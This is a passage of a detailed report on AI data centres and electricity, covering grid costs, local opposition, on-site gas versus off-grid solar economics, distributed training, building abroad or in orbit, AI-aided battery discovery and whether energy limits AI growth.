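In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged to protect consumers from these costs. Bowring says they can't keep that pledge under PJM's current rules, because data centres and households buy capacity in the same auction. He wants data centres to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. Either option would also protect households from paying for data centres that never open.

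### Local opposition

Higher bills have helped turn local people against data centres. In a summer 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area, including 70% of those under 30. Arshad reports that voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026.

That result is lopsided, but the places that voted aren't typical, because measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. The number of measures is also a poor guide to how much capacity voters blocked. A developer who loses one vote can try another county, although it may have to join the back of a different grid queue.

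Officials can also stop projects without a vote. Song and colleagues report that a utility authority near Detroit suspended water supply to one data centre for 12 months. The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS says that opposition has led to the cancellation of some major projects and that states are considering new taxes, restrictions and moratoriums. It warns that this makes future growth in AI capacity harder to predict.

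Abroad, several grid operators have stopped taking new applications because they lack capacity. Pauses were in force in Denmark, the Netherlands and the Canadian province of Alberta when Song and colleagues wrote their review. The Netherlands now gives homes, hospitals, schools and defence priority for connections. Ireland has ended its pause, but since December 2025 it has required large new data centres to provide generation on site or nearby.

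## On-site power and the cost of waiting

Developers who don't want to wait years for a grid connection can build their own power plants. Electricity from these plants can cost several times as much as grid power. But electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so starting a year earlier is often worth the extra expense.

### What a year's delay costs

Epoch AI puts the cost of the New Carlisle campus at $35 billion for 1.1 GW, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI's Updated Data Centers Database*. That is about $32 billion per gigawatt for construction and chips, or $6.4 billion a year spread over five years. Running at a constant 1 GW for a year uses 8.76 TWh of electricity, which costs $0.44 billion at 5 cents per kWh. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total annual cost by about 6%.

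A more detailed model from Epoch AI gives a similar answer. It puts the yearly cost of a US data centre with 1 GW of IT power at $8.5 billion, including financing, staff and taxes. The servers draw 71% of their capacity on average, cooling and other overhead add 14%, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kWh:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = $591 million

Electricity makes up 7% of the total yearly cost. That share depends mostly on how long the chips stay useful. If they last three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion and electricity falls below 5% of it. If they last seven, the yearly cost is $7 billion and electricity's share is about 8%.

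Suppose the chips have arrived but the site has to wait a year for power. If the hardware has a useful life of five years, the delay wastes a fifth of its value, or $6.4 billion. Spread over the 43.8 TWh the site would use in five years, that is 14.6 cents per kWh. The developer could pay almost 20 cents per kWh instead of 5 and still break even by opening a year sooner.

This example uses assumptions that make waiting look expensive. The building will outlast its first chips, so a year's delay wastes less than a fifth of the building's value. A developer who hasn't bought the chips yet can order them later and may get better ones. That developer would lose a year's profit, which could be more or less than $6.4 billion.

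### Building times

Data centre campuses open in stages, so their building times depend on which stage is used as the endpoint. Epoch AI measures the time from the first visible land clearing to first operation, and then the time until the campus reaches 1 GW. Satellite images don't show servers being installed, so Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished.

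| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, 140 MW | 122 days |
| Largest AI sites, from empty land to first operation | Under 2 years |
| OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 GW | About 2 years (planned) |
| Solar farm with batteries | 2 years |
| Grid connection, depending on the state | 2.5–5 years |
| Gas plant with newly ordered turbines | 4 years |

The data centre times come from *What you need to know about AI data centers* (Ostrovsky and Epoch AI). The power supply times are assumptions used in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). The grid times in that paper are for power plants, not data centres.

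Many developers want on-site power mainly to run data centres that are finished but not yet connected to the grid. Abilene, for example, is designed to start on its own gas generators and connect to the grid as it grows.

### On-site gas

xAI showed how quickly on-site gas could work. Others had told the company that Colossus 1 would take two years, but it assembled gas turbines on the site and opened in 2024 after 122 days. By 2025 the site was using grid power at off-peak times and its own generators at peak times.

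xAI got power quickly, but its turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and Epoch AI says the company may have installed some before it had permits. In 2025, University of Tennessee researchers working for TIME found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, had spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived. The timing suggests the turbines were the source, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out others.

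Pollution rules also limit the alternatives. In the United States, a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces major permitting requirements. Gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach that limit within hours, which makes them impractical as a main supply.

The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply data centres with around 15–27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images it checked for its April 2026 report showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the US projects.

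A site without a grid connection needs spare generators, which is one reason the IEA estimates that developers must overbuild by 30–70%. For example, five 200 MW turbines could supply a 1 GW site, but it would need two more, or 40% extra capacity, to keep running at full power if one broke down while another was off for maintenance.

At $3,000 per kilowatt, overbuilding a 1 GW plant by 30–70% adds $0.9–2.1 billion. If idle hardware costs $6.4 billion a year, the spare turbines pay for themselves if they bring the opening forward by two to four months. The whole plant would cost $3.9–5.1 billion. Even if it ran for only two years and was then worthless, that would be less than the $12.8 billion cost of leaving the hardware idle for that time. Fuel would make little difference to this comparison, because gas at $4 per million British thermal units adds 4.6 cents per kWh by Newkirk and colleagues'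 figures for small gas plants, about the same as the grid price assumed above.

This assumes the turbines arrive in time. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster route for data centres at scale because of the turbine backlog. A gigawatt site may also need a large new gas pipeline, which a 140 MW site can often avoid.

If the IEA's 15–27 GW includes spare generators, the generators could serve only about 9–21 GW of demand. That is between an eighth and just over a quarter of the 74 GW that Smith and colleagues expect US data centres to draw on average in 2030, so most data centres would still depend on the grid.

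### Solar panels and batteries instead

Newkirk and colleagues asked whether off-grid solar could beat both gas and the grid. They modelled a training site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which needs about 131 MW at its peak, at 4,317 points spread across the continental United States. At each point they compared four designs:

- solar panels and batteries supplying direct current (DC), the form of electricity that chips use
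- solar panels and batteries supplying alternating current (AC), the form that the grid uses
- gas turbines with diesel backup
- a grid connection

The off-grid designs had to meet the site's full demand in at least 99% of the hours in a year. Panels and batteries produce direct current, so the DC design needs no inverters to convert it and wastes less energy. On average, its electricity costs 18% less than the AC design's.

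The researchers then added the value of the computing that a site loses before it opens:

lost computing = number of GPUs × hours of waiting × $2.40

The $2.40 is the market price of renting an H100 for an hour, from a May 2025 index. At that price, a year's delay costs this site $2.1 billion. The electricity for an hour of H100 use costs less than 5 cents at the grid price assumed above, because the chip and its share of the server use about 0.91 kWh.

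The speed-adjusted cost of energy combines the two:

adjusted cost = [Σ (C + O + L) / 1.07^(t + 0.5)] / [Σ E / 1.07^(t + 0.5)]

For each year t, C is construction spending, O is running costs, L is lost computing and E is the electricity delivered. Dividing by the power of 1.07 discounts later years by 7% a year. The result is in dollars per kWh, so we can compare a slow, cheap power source directly with a fast, expensive one.

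The results for a site in southeastern Colorado show how much the adjustment matters.

| Design | Opens after | Electricity alone, per kWh | Including lost computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC solar and batteries | 2 years | $0.29 | $0.73 |
| AC solar and batteries | 2 years | $0.37 | $0.82 |
| Gas turbines | 4 years | $0.17 | $1.26 |

Gas power costs 40% less than DC solar here, but the two extra years of waiting make it 72% more expensive.

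Across the country, DC solar had the lowest adjusted cost in 85% of locations, the grid in 15% and gas in none. If a gas plant took three years instead of four, DC solar would have the lowest adjusted cost in 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%. The grid did best where connections were quick and power was reasonably cheap, as in Maine, East Texas and Georgia.

The cost of solar depends more on the worst weather than on total sunshine, because the batteries have to last through the longest cloudy spell. Power cost $0.21 per kWh at a site in dry western Colorado and $0.61 at one in foggy northern California, although both get about the same yearly sunshine. The model slightly underestimates the cost of solar because it uses a typical weather year. Designs based on actual years from 2010 to 2023 cost a median of 4.5% more.

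### How far to trust the 85%

The result depends heavily on how long a gas plant takes to open. Newkirk and colleagues' sensitivity figures imply that a gas plant in southeastern Colorado would match DC solar if it opened in about 2.3 years. The model assumes that every turbine takes three years to arrive, but some small ones arrive sooner. The model also leaves out gas engines and fuel cells, which developers can use to avoid the turbine queue. The study therefore shows that solar can beat a newly ordered gas turbine, but not that it can beat every kind of on-site gas.

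The comparison with the grid depends just as much on the value of computing. In half of the locations, DC solar beats the grid only if a GPU-hour is worth more than about $1.61. The assumed value of $2.40 is well above that, but it is the full rental price. A developer who hasn't bought the chips yet would lose less than that by waiting, because they would also postpone paying for the chips.

An earlier version of Epoch AI's cost model put the yearly cost of a data centre full of H100 servers at $10.8 million per megawatt of IT power. At 8.5 kW for a server with eight GPUs, that is roughly $1.30 per GPU-hour, which leaves a profit of $1.10 from the $2.40 rental price. If a GPU-hour is valued at this profit instead of the full rental price, the grid would beat DC solar in more than half of the locations. The full $2.40 is more appropriate for a company whose chips would otherwise sit idle,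 and a leading AI company may value its computing at more than that.

Solar's advantage over gas is more robust when the gas plant is slow to come online. In southeastern Colorado, DC solar beats a gas plant that takes four years as long as a GPU-hour is worth more than about $0.43.

Land is a bigger problem than the study suggests. One of its designs, for a sunny site in southern California, uses 447 MW of panels to supply a 65 MW data centre. At 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels, a 1 GW data centre would need about 28,500 acres (115 square kilometres), or 33 times the area of the Abilene site. The price of land hardly affects the result, but the model includes no delay for acquiring it. If buying the land and getting permission added a year, the adjusted cost of DC solar in southeastern Colorado would rise from $0.73 to $1.00.

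The two-year building time also depends on China's battery industry. An expert told the researchers that a large order takes about 12 months to arrive through existing supply chains, but building a new supply base, for example after export restrictions, would take 18–36 months. At the upper end, getting the batteries alone would take longer than the two years estimated for the whole project.

The Californian design needs 16 GWh of batteries for each gigawatt of data centre, about 3% of what the world is expected to install in 2026. A developer could buy that many for one site, but if all 26 GW of AI capacity added in 2026 used this design, it would need nearly 80% of the world's new storage and four times as many solar panels as US developers planned to install that year.

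The DC equipment is another risk because some of the safety devices aren't yet on sale and few electricians have worked on such systems. A developer could use the AC design instead, which costs more but lets the site open just as soon.

Finally, the 85% figure is a share of locations, not of projects. The study gives a patch of empty desert the same weight as a patch of northern Virginia, where far more developers want to build.

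### Splitting training between sites

Developers can also move computing to places that already have spare power. Training is harder to move than inference because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed training" for training that one organisation coordinates across several distant sites.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run split between 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas plant with 300–800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable would link them in a ring. The run would repeat four steps:

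1. Each site takes a share of a batch of training data and runs it through its own copy of the model.
2. It calculates how the model's parameters should change to do better on that data.
3. The sites send these changes around the ring and combine them.
4. Every site updates its copy and starts on the next batch.

Epoch AI's example is a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. That takes 1.8 million updates, so finishing in 100 days leaves about 4.8 seconds for each. Each exchange of data takes about 220 milliseconds. Light takes 24 milliseconds of that to travel through 4,800 km of fibre, and sending the data takes most of the rest. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, training would take at most 5% longer.

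The network of fibre and switches would need links that carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. It would cost about $410 million, less than 0.2% of the roughly $240 billion for the buildings and servers.

Distributed training removes the need to find 10 GW in one place, but power is still the plan's main weakness. Epoch AI doubts that these plants could spare so much capacity, and uses them only to show that enough probably exists nearby. The sites would also still have to wait in the connection queue. Epoch AI notes that requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months, and every site in the design is larger than that. The developer would also need permits for 23 sites and for cables across several states.

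Companies have already used multi-site training on a smaller scale. Google has used it for models including Gemini, according to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, and in 2025 Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centres 1,000 km apart.

A newer method needs far less communication between sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with links of only 2–5 gigabits per second. Each site works independently for longer and doesn't have to stop when another fails. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. This is good evidence that the method works on small models, but the model in Epoch AI's example is 6,000 times larger.

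Volunteers and small companies also train models together over the public internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that the computing power used in these projects is growing about 20-fold a year, but predicts that they will fall short of the largest companies' training runs this decade.

Epoch AI expected companies to keep preferring single large campuses, because they are simpler and more reliable, as long as these campuses grew fast enough. But Microsoft plans to link its largest sites for training, so distributed training may spread before a power shortage forces companies to use it.

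### Building abroad

Distance from users is rarely a reason to keep a data centre at home. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel the 10,000 km from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. Self-driving cars and video games are among the few uses that need a nearby site.

Few countries could host a large share of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI compared 30 GW, the upper end of its forecast for US AI data centres in late 2027, with the average power generated in several countries.

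| Country | 30 GW as a share of average generation |
|---|---|
| China | 2.5% |
| United States | 5% |
| Japan | 25% |
| France | 50% |
| United Kingdom | 90% |

A single 1 GW site is much more manageable because it would use 3% of average generation even in the United Kingdom. Building in several countries could therefore relieve a US shortage, but of the other countries in the table, only China could replace the United States as the main host.

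Construction can also be cheaper abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the average cost at about $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. The difference would save $4 billion on a 1 GW site, or around an eighth of the total cost including chips. But cheap buildings and plentiful power don't guarantee a large AI site. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

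Building abroad is the most established of these alternatives, since companies already run many data centres outside the United States. But a new site may still wait a long time to connect to the local grid, and building abroad also brings political and military risks. The IEA reports that attackers have targeted data centres in conflict zones.

### Data centres in orbit

In a suitable orbit, solar panels get almost constant sunlight, so a data centre there would need few batteries and no grid connection. Supplying 1 GW would take about 3 square kilometres of panels at 25% efficiency. The data centre would have to radiate away all its heat, because space has no air or water to carry it off. A flat radiator at 27 °C that gives off heat from both sides would need to be about 1.1 square kilometres per gigawatt, even if it absorbed no heat from the Sun or the Earth.

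Free sunlight in orbit would save only the 6–7% of a ground site's cost that goes on electricity. An orbital site would need no land or building, but it would need satellites, radiators and rocket launches. Broken chips would also be much harder to replace.

*Terrestrial Energy Supply Constraints*, an unsigned cost model, finds that electricity on the ground would have to cost $0.31 per kWh for orbital data centers to compete in 2026, and that no price would be high enough from 2028. The paper describes $0.31 as implausible across the power system as a whole, but Newkirk and colleagues calculate a similar cost, $0.29, for off-grid DC solar in Colorado. The model assumes that satellites' manufacturing costs, lifetimes and financing never improve. Such improvements could change the result between 2035 and 2040, according to the paper.

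The better argument for orbital data centres is that they avoid grid queues and local opposition. But they would save time only if companies could build and launch the satellites faster than others could build power plants on the ground. No one has run an orbital data centre close to the scale of the largest ground sites, so estimates rest on untested assumptions about launches, cooling and repairs.

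## Do AI and energy technology speed each other up?

AI spending is speeding up a few energy technologies, mainly gas turbines, nuclear power and multi-day energy storage. It has done little for solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which were already improving for other reasons. AI has begun to help battery research, but most of the time needed to bring a new battery to market comes after discovery.

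### Four kinds of link

Two technologies can be linked in timing in four ways:

- A common cause drives both.
- Demand from one pays for the other.
- One improves research into the other.
- One has to wait for the other.

One technology can speed up the other through demand or research. Their timing is also linked when one has to wait for the other, but this slows down the one that waits. A common cause can also advance both at once, even if neither affects the other.

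They can also advance at the same time with no link at all. If AI computing grows by a factor g each year and battery output by a factor h, then after t years

ln(computing) = constant + t ln g
ln(battery output) = constant + t ln h

Both are straight lines over time, so they correlate perfectly whatever g and h are. The fact that both rise is therefore no evidence of a link. A better test is whether an unexpected jump in one goes along with an unexpected jump in the other.

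### Separate histories

Consumer electronics come closest to being a common cause of growth in batteries and AI. Camcorders, laptops and phones gave lithium-ion batteries their first large market, while video games paid for the early GPUs. That link has since weakened. Battery demand grew more than 40-fold between 2010 and 2024, according to the IEA, and portable electronics now make up 5% of it. Electric vehicles account for about 75% and stationary storage for 15%. AI computing grew because researchers found that larger models trained on more data worked better, and then because ChatGPT brought in customers.

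The IEA also reports that lithium-ion progress has accelerated since 2023. Demand from carmakers explains this much better than ChatGPT's release in late 2022, because data centres buy only a tiny share of the world's batteries. The battery maker CATL alone spent over $2.5 billion on research and development in 2024.

It isn't very surprising that good batteries and capable AI arrived at around the same time. If two unrelated technologies each mature at a random moment in a 50-year period, the chance that they mature within ten years of each other is 1 − (40/50)², or 36%.

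### Where AI spending is large enough to matter

Data-centre companies mostly support new energy technology by signing contracts to buy a plant's output for years. The developer can then show lenders a guaranteed income and borrow the money to build.

A contract does most for a technology that has few other buyers, because learning curves depend on cumulative output. If data centres added 3% to the cumulative output of lithium-ion batteries, a 20% learning rate would lower the price by only 1%. If a company that had made 1 GWh of a new battery won an order for 30 GWh, its output would double almost five times, and the same learning rate would cut the price by about two-thirds. (Nobody knows the real learning rate for a battery as new as iron-air.)

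| Technology | Demand from data centres | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage lasting 8 hours or more | 0.3 GW at Pine Island | 0.5 GW operating outside China | 60% |
| Gas turbines | 5–29 GW ordered in 2025 | About 130 GW ordered worldwide | 4–23% |
| Solar | At most about 40 TWh more a year | 636 TWh of growth in 2025 | 6% |
| Lithium-ion storage | 4.9 GW in the US in 2026 | 188 GW worldwide | 3% |

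The turbine figures come from the IEA, which counted 54 GW of US orders in 2025. It could trace only about 10% of these, or 5 GW, directly to data centres. Another 24 GW went to states with large or fast-growing data centre demand, but buyers there had other reasons to order turbines too, so 29 GW is an upper limit on orders for data centres. The solar figure assumes that solar supplies all the growth the IEA expects in data centres' use of renewable power.

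Even a modest share of turbine orders can matter when factories are full. AI demand has helped persuade the big manufacturers to expand, and it has attracted new ones. Boom Supersonic, an American company developing an airliner, plans to be able to make 2 GW of turbines a year by 2028. But until new factories open, extra orders mainly raise prices and make other buyers wait longer.

AI companies signed firm contracts for 7.1 GW from existing nuclear plants between 2024 and early 2026, but only some of these contracts add power, by paying for restarts or upgrades. Others buy the output of reactors that are already running, such as Amazon's contract for up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. These add no power now, though they may keep a reactor open longer.

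The deals for small modular reactors are much larger. They grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW, according to the IEA, but they are conditional and don't yet have firm financing. Advanced geothermal is such a small industry that one customer can make a large difference. Meta has agreed to buy up to 150 MW from Sage Geosystems, more than 40 times the capacity of Fervo's pilot plant in Nevada.

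Technology companies sign about 40% of corporate contracts for renewable power, according to the IEA. That makes them important to individual wind and solar developers. But households, utilities and governments buy far more solar panels than companies do through such contracts, so AI has little effect on panel prices.

### What share prices show

The IEA looked for the same pattern in the stock market. It tested whether energy companies' shares had begun to move more closely with AI companies' shares after ChatGPT's release. In simplified form, the test is

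energy return = a + b × AI return + c × (AI return × after) + controls

where "return" is the daily change in price, and "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from December 2022. The controls include broad market movements and changes in US energy policy. If a 1% rise in AI shares went with a 0.3% rise in an energy share before ChatGPT and a 0.8% rise afterwards, c would be 0.5.

The IEA's test uses daily changes, which makes it better than comparing two rising curves. For most energy companies, including US utilities, the IEA found no statistically significant change in their link to AI. The link strengthened most for makers of large turbines and grid equipment and for US nuclear companies.

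The companies' total market values show a similar pattern. Between December 2022 and January 2026, US utilities outside the main data centre regions gained 17% and those inside them gained 38%, while the S&P 500 gained over 70%. Some equipment and nuclear companies gained more than AI companies did.

Share prices reflect expected profits, though, which a shortage can raise without any technical progress. A turbine maker that raises its prices by half but builds no more turbines becomes more valuable. The study is therefore good evidence of where investors expect AI money to go, but weaker evidence of innovation. The lack of a general rise is easier to interpret, because AI is a small customer for the energy industry as a whole. The IEA expects data centres to require $0.5–1 trillion of energy investment through 2030, or 3–6% of the industry's roughly $18 trillion total.

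### Two AI-aided battery projects

*Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for solid electrolytes by Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The researchers generated candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. They then used fast AI models to remove most of the candidates and slower physics calculations to check the rest.

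| Step | Materials left |
|---|---|
| Candidates generated | 32,598,079 |
| Predicted to be stable | 589,609 |
| Contain enough lithium and block electrons | 8,795 |
| Withstand a battery's voltages | 583 |
| Let lithium move easily | 147 |
| Cheap, soft and light enough | 23 |

The computing took under 80 hours on about 1,000 virtual machines. Eighteen of the 23 finalists had compositions that nobody had reported before.

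In the laboratory, the team tried to make three finalists and a new crystal form of a known compound. Three of the four attempts produced the known compound in its usual form. The fourth produced a new compound, Na₂LiYCl₆, but its conductivity at 100 °C was 55 times lower than the model had predicted for room temperature. Ions move more slowly at lower temperatures, so based on the measured activation energy of 0.6 electronvolts, the conductivity at room temperature would be several thousand times lower than predicted.

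The IEA counts what appears to be the same project among AI's successes, and says its candidate material could cut batteries' lithium needs by about 70%. The material replaces two of every three lithium atoms in the electrolyte with sodium. But the lithium that stores a battery's energy is in the electrodes, so the saving for a whole battery would be much smaller.

A Chinese project went further, using AI to find an additive for iron-chromium flow batteries, which store energy in liquid pumped from tanks past electrodes. According to 上观新闻's *AI提出给电池加维生素C，打破人类思维定式，助我国科学家取得突破* (2026), an AI agent from Shanghai AI Laboratory searched hundreds of thousands of substances and ranked vitamin C first. The researchers were sceptical, but experiments showed that it worked. Vitamin C is an antioxidant, so it helps keep the dissolved metals in the right chemical state.

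The team then adjusted the rest of the recipe over several rounds of AI suggestions and experiments. The new liquid has reached customers and is now in use at several storage stations, less than a year after the AI's suggestion. The reported gains are 5% more storage capacity, 3.5% better efficiency and 20% lower cost. These figures are for the whole new recipe, so vitamin C may account for only part of the gains, and the report doesn't describe a comparison with identical batteries that lacked it.

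### Objections to the discovery claims

The best-known dispute is about GNoME, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind that predicted around 380,000 stable crystals. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined a random sample in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*. No crystal in the sample was credible, useful and novel all at once, according to 404 Media's *Google Says It Discovered Millions of New Materials With AI*. The two chemists also objected to calling the crystals "materials" before anyone had shown a use for them, but expected the full list to contain some strikingly new compounds.

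Making the compounds is also slow. One Giant Leap's *AI and the new materials boom* compares the full list with 41 new compounds made, about one for every 9,000 predictions. The essay *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* argues that the bottleneck is experimental data and that AI companies in the field are still hiring too few experimentalists.

That data has systematic gaps. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (Cheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that scientists seldom publish failed experiments, so the data contains many recipes that worked and few that didn't. Papers also often report conductivity without the pressure, density or temperature that applied. A good conductor can still make a bad electrolyte if it cracks, reacts with the electrodes or loses contact with them. *The data-only illusion in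 materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026) likewise concludes that AI needs to be combined with chemical insight.

These objections apply most to systems that predict crystals in bulk, and less to the vitamin C project, where the AI searched the literature to meet a specific need, the substance was already cheap and available, and chemists tested each suggestion.

### Grids and fusion

AI can also help run existing equipment. The IEA describes a forecasting model in Chile that is up to 15% more accurate than earlier industry standards, so the grid can use more wind power. In eight European countries, AI controls heating and cooling in 250,000 buildings and can cut demand by 2 GW when the grid is short of power.

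IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) argues that AI could free large amounts of transmission capacity without new lines. A power line can safely carry more power on a cold, windy day, and software can adjust the line's limit using sensor readings and weather forecasts. AI could also speed up the studies needed to connect power plants to the grid. Halving the time that studies and negotiations take for US plants would save about 17 months, but the utility would still have to build the grid upgrades.

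Energy companies have been slow to adopt these tools. They cite a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Many regulated utilities also earn a return on the equipment they buy, which gives them a reason to prefer a new power line to cheaper software. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasts this slow adoption with the surge in data centres' electricity use.

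AI can help control plasma, the hot gas inside a fusion reactor. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used an AI controller at the DIII-D experiment in San Diego to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it. This helps with one of many obstacles to a working fusion power plant.

### If research became ten times faster

If AI made the discovery of battery materials ten times faster and changed nothing else, a new battery for grid storage would still have to pass through several stages. The durations here are illustrative.

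| Stage | Today | Faster discovery only | Later stages faster too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 5 years | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ageing tests | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Pilot production line | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Full-size factory | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Permit for the storage site | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Construction of the site | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 16 years | 11.5 | 6.5 |

Ten times faster discovery cuts the total by only 28%. The general rule is

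overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

where p is discovery's share of the total time and s is how much faster it becomes. Here p is 5/16 and s is 10, so the whole process becomes 1.4 times as fast. Even instant discovery would leave 11 years. Simply halving every later stage would save 5.5 years, more than the 4.5 saved by the tenfold improvement in discovery.

The later stages are slow for different reasons. A cell that must last 2,000 charging cycles needs almost two years of testing at three cycles a day. Heating the cells ages them faster, but it can also cause failures that wouldn't happen in normal use. Workers on a pilot line have to show that they can make thousands of nearly identical cells, and a factory needs machines that other companies must first build.

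For some technologies, faster discovery would save no time. Solid-state cells already work, as Pasternack describes, and their makers are now trying to mass-produce them. Solid-state plants account for 1% of the battery manufacturing capacity that companies have built or committed to, according to the IEA. Making more gas turbines also requires no new discoveries, but it does require castings, factory space and workers.

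The thought experiment understates the benefit of faster discovery because it measures only how long the first product takes. Faster discovery also supplies more candidates, so the one that reaches the factory may be better, but only if there are enough laboratories to test them. Some discoveries can also skip most of the stages. Vitamin C, for example, went into an existing battery design and needed no new kind of factory.

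### The case for speeding up the later stages

Advanced AI might also help make and test new materials, not just discover them. MIT News quotes the journalist David Rotman's view that companies with AI-run laboratories could shorten discovery "from decades to a few years or less". These laboratories use robots to make and test materials, which could also supply the missing data on failures. Latitude Media's *Inside a $300 million bet on AI for materials discovery* reports that Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a co-founder of the start-up Periodic Labs, became more optimistic as language models got better at physics and coding and laboratory robots could run more experiments. Cubuk has a financial interest in being right, but language models and laboratory robots have both improved in these ways.

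AI can shorten battery ageing tests by predicting their results. In 2019, researchers at Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute predicted the lifetimes of iron-phosphate cells from their first 100 cycles, with an average error of about 9%. The method is harder to trust for a new chemistry, which may fail in ways that were not in the model's training data.

Factories could improve too. The IEA attributes about half of the cost gap between European and Chinese batteries to China's more efficient production, which relies on advanced automation. *SES AI eyes robotics boom with 'vibe research' tool for battery materials* (Nam, 2026) describes a company that makes cells and uses AI to search for new materials, so it can quickly pass results between the two. If capable robots become cheap, they could also help build factories and power plants. But companies worldwide installed about as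 many industrial robots in 2024 as in previous years, so this had not yet begun on a large scale.

Such improvements might cut the total to 6.5 years (last column of the table), and the permit would then be the longest stage. AI can draft an application and help officials check it, but only a change in the law can shorten a legally required comment period.

Cheaper energy would do little to speed up AI in return, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Getting power sooner would help much more, and that depends mostly on the later stages.

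### Waiting for each other

Individual data centres clearly have to wait for power, but AI computing overall is still growing far faster than the electricity supply.

Batteries may delay the widespread use of robots. The IEA estimates that energy density would have to double for a robot to work as long a shift as a human, which would take around ten years at today's rate of improvement. It concludes that widespread use of industrial robots will probably require new battery technologies. However, it assumes that today's industrial robots have packs that store about 110 Wh/kg, while typical nickel-based car packs already store 160–220 Wh/kg. Robot makers could therefore get much of the improvement by using better existing cells, although small packs need relatively more casing and robots need high bursts of power. Robots can also swap or recharge batteries during a shift.

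Developers of small modular reactors need firm orders to finance their first plants, but AI companies hesitate to make firm commitments until a plant has worked. Each side can reasonably wait for the other, which is one reason the IEA expects public money to play an important role. If AI companies cut their spending before the first reactors open around 2030, much of the 45 GW could disappear.

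## Does energy hold AI back? The argument, premise by premise

Energy already delays some data centres. Whether it slows AI as a whole depends on five claims:

1. AI progress and AI use depend on growing amounts of computing.
2. More computing needs more power.
3. Power can't grow fast enough.
4. Efficiency, higher prices and relocation can't make up the difference.
5. Nothing else runs short first.

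If all five premises are true, energy is the binding constraint on AI. The first two are mostly true. The next two hold in some regions but are doubtful worldwide. The last is the weakest, because memory chips are scarce now and money could run short before electricity does. The argument applies only to data centres, because how long a robot or drone can run has little to do with power plants and grids.

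### Who holds what

AI companies have been among the most vocal in warning of a power shortage. Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028, and called this a significant challenge. The estimate looks sound so far. The United States has roughly 25 GW of AI capacity in late 2026, about half of the world's total. At the recent growth rate, American capacity would reach 50 GW around the start of 2028. But Anthropic was asking for federal action on energy, which gave it a reason to stress the difficulty.

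*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. The paper treats AI as a contest between countries. McKinsey's *Powering AI* forecasts that the United States will need 30–55 GW more capacity by 2030 than companies have committed to build, and suggests that power could become scarcer than computing. McKinsey sells advice to the power companies that would build that capacity.

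Grid operators are worried too. Works in Progress reports that PJM's chief executive said, "We need capacity – a lot of capacity". MISO, which runs the grid from Minnesota to Louisiana, warned that the risk of shortages could grow without new plants. Operators have little to gain from optimism, because customers notice blackouts more than they notice spare capacity.

On the other side, Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky later made much the same argument for Epoch, mainly because power costs so little compared with chips. Epoch has done paid work for OpenAI, but its conclusion conflicts with what AI companies were telling the government.

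Epoch's emphasis had shifted during 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which its researchers wrote with colleagues at Georgetown University and the Centre for the Governance of AI, projected that the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 GW of power and $200 billion of hardware. At the time, Epoch thought companies would probably find the chips and the money but might run short of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

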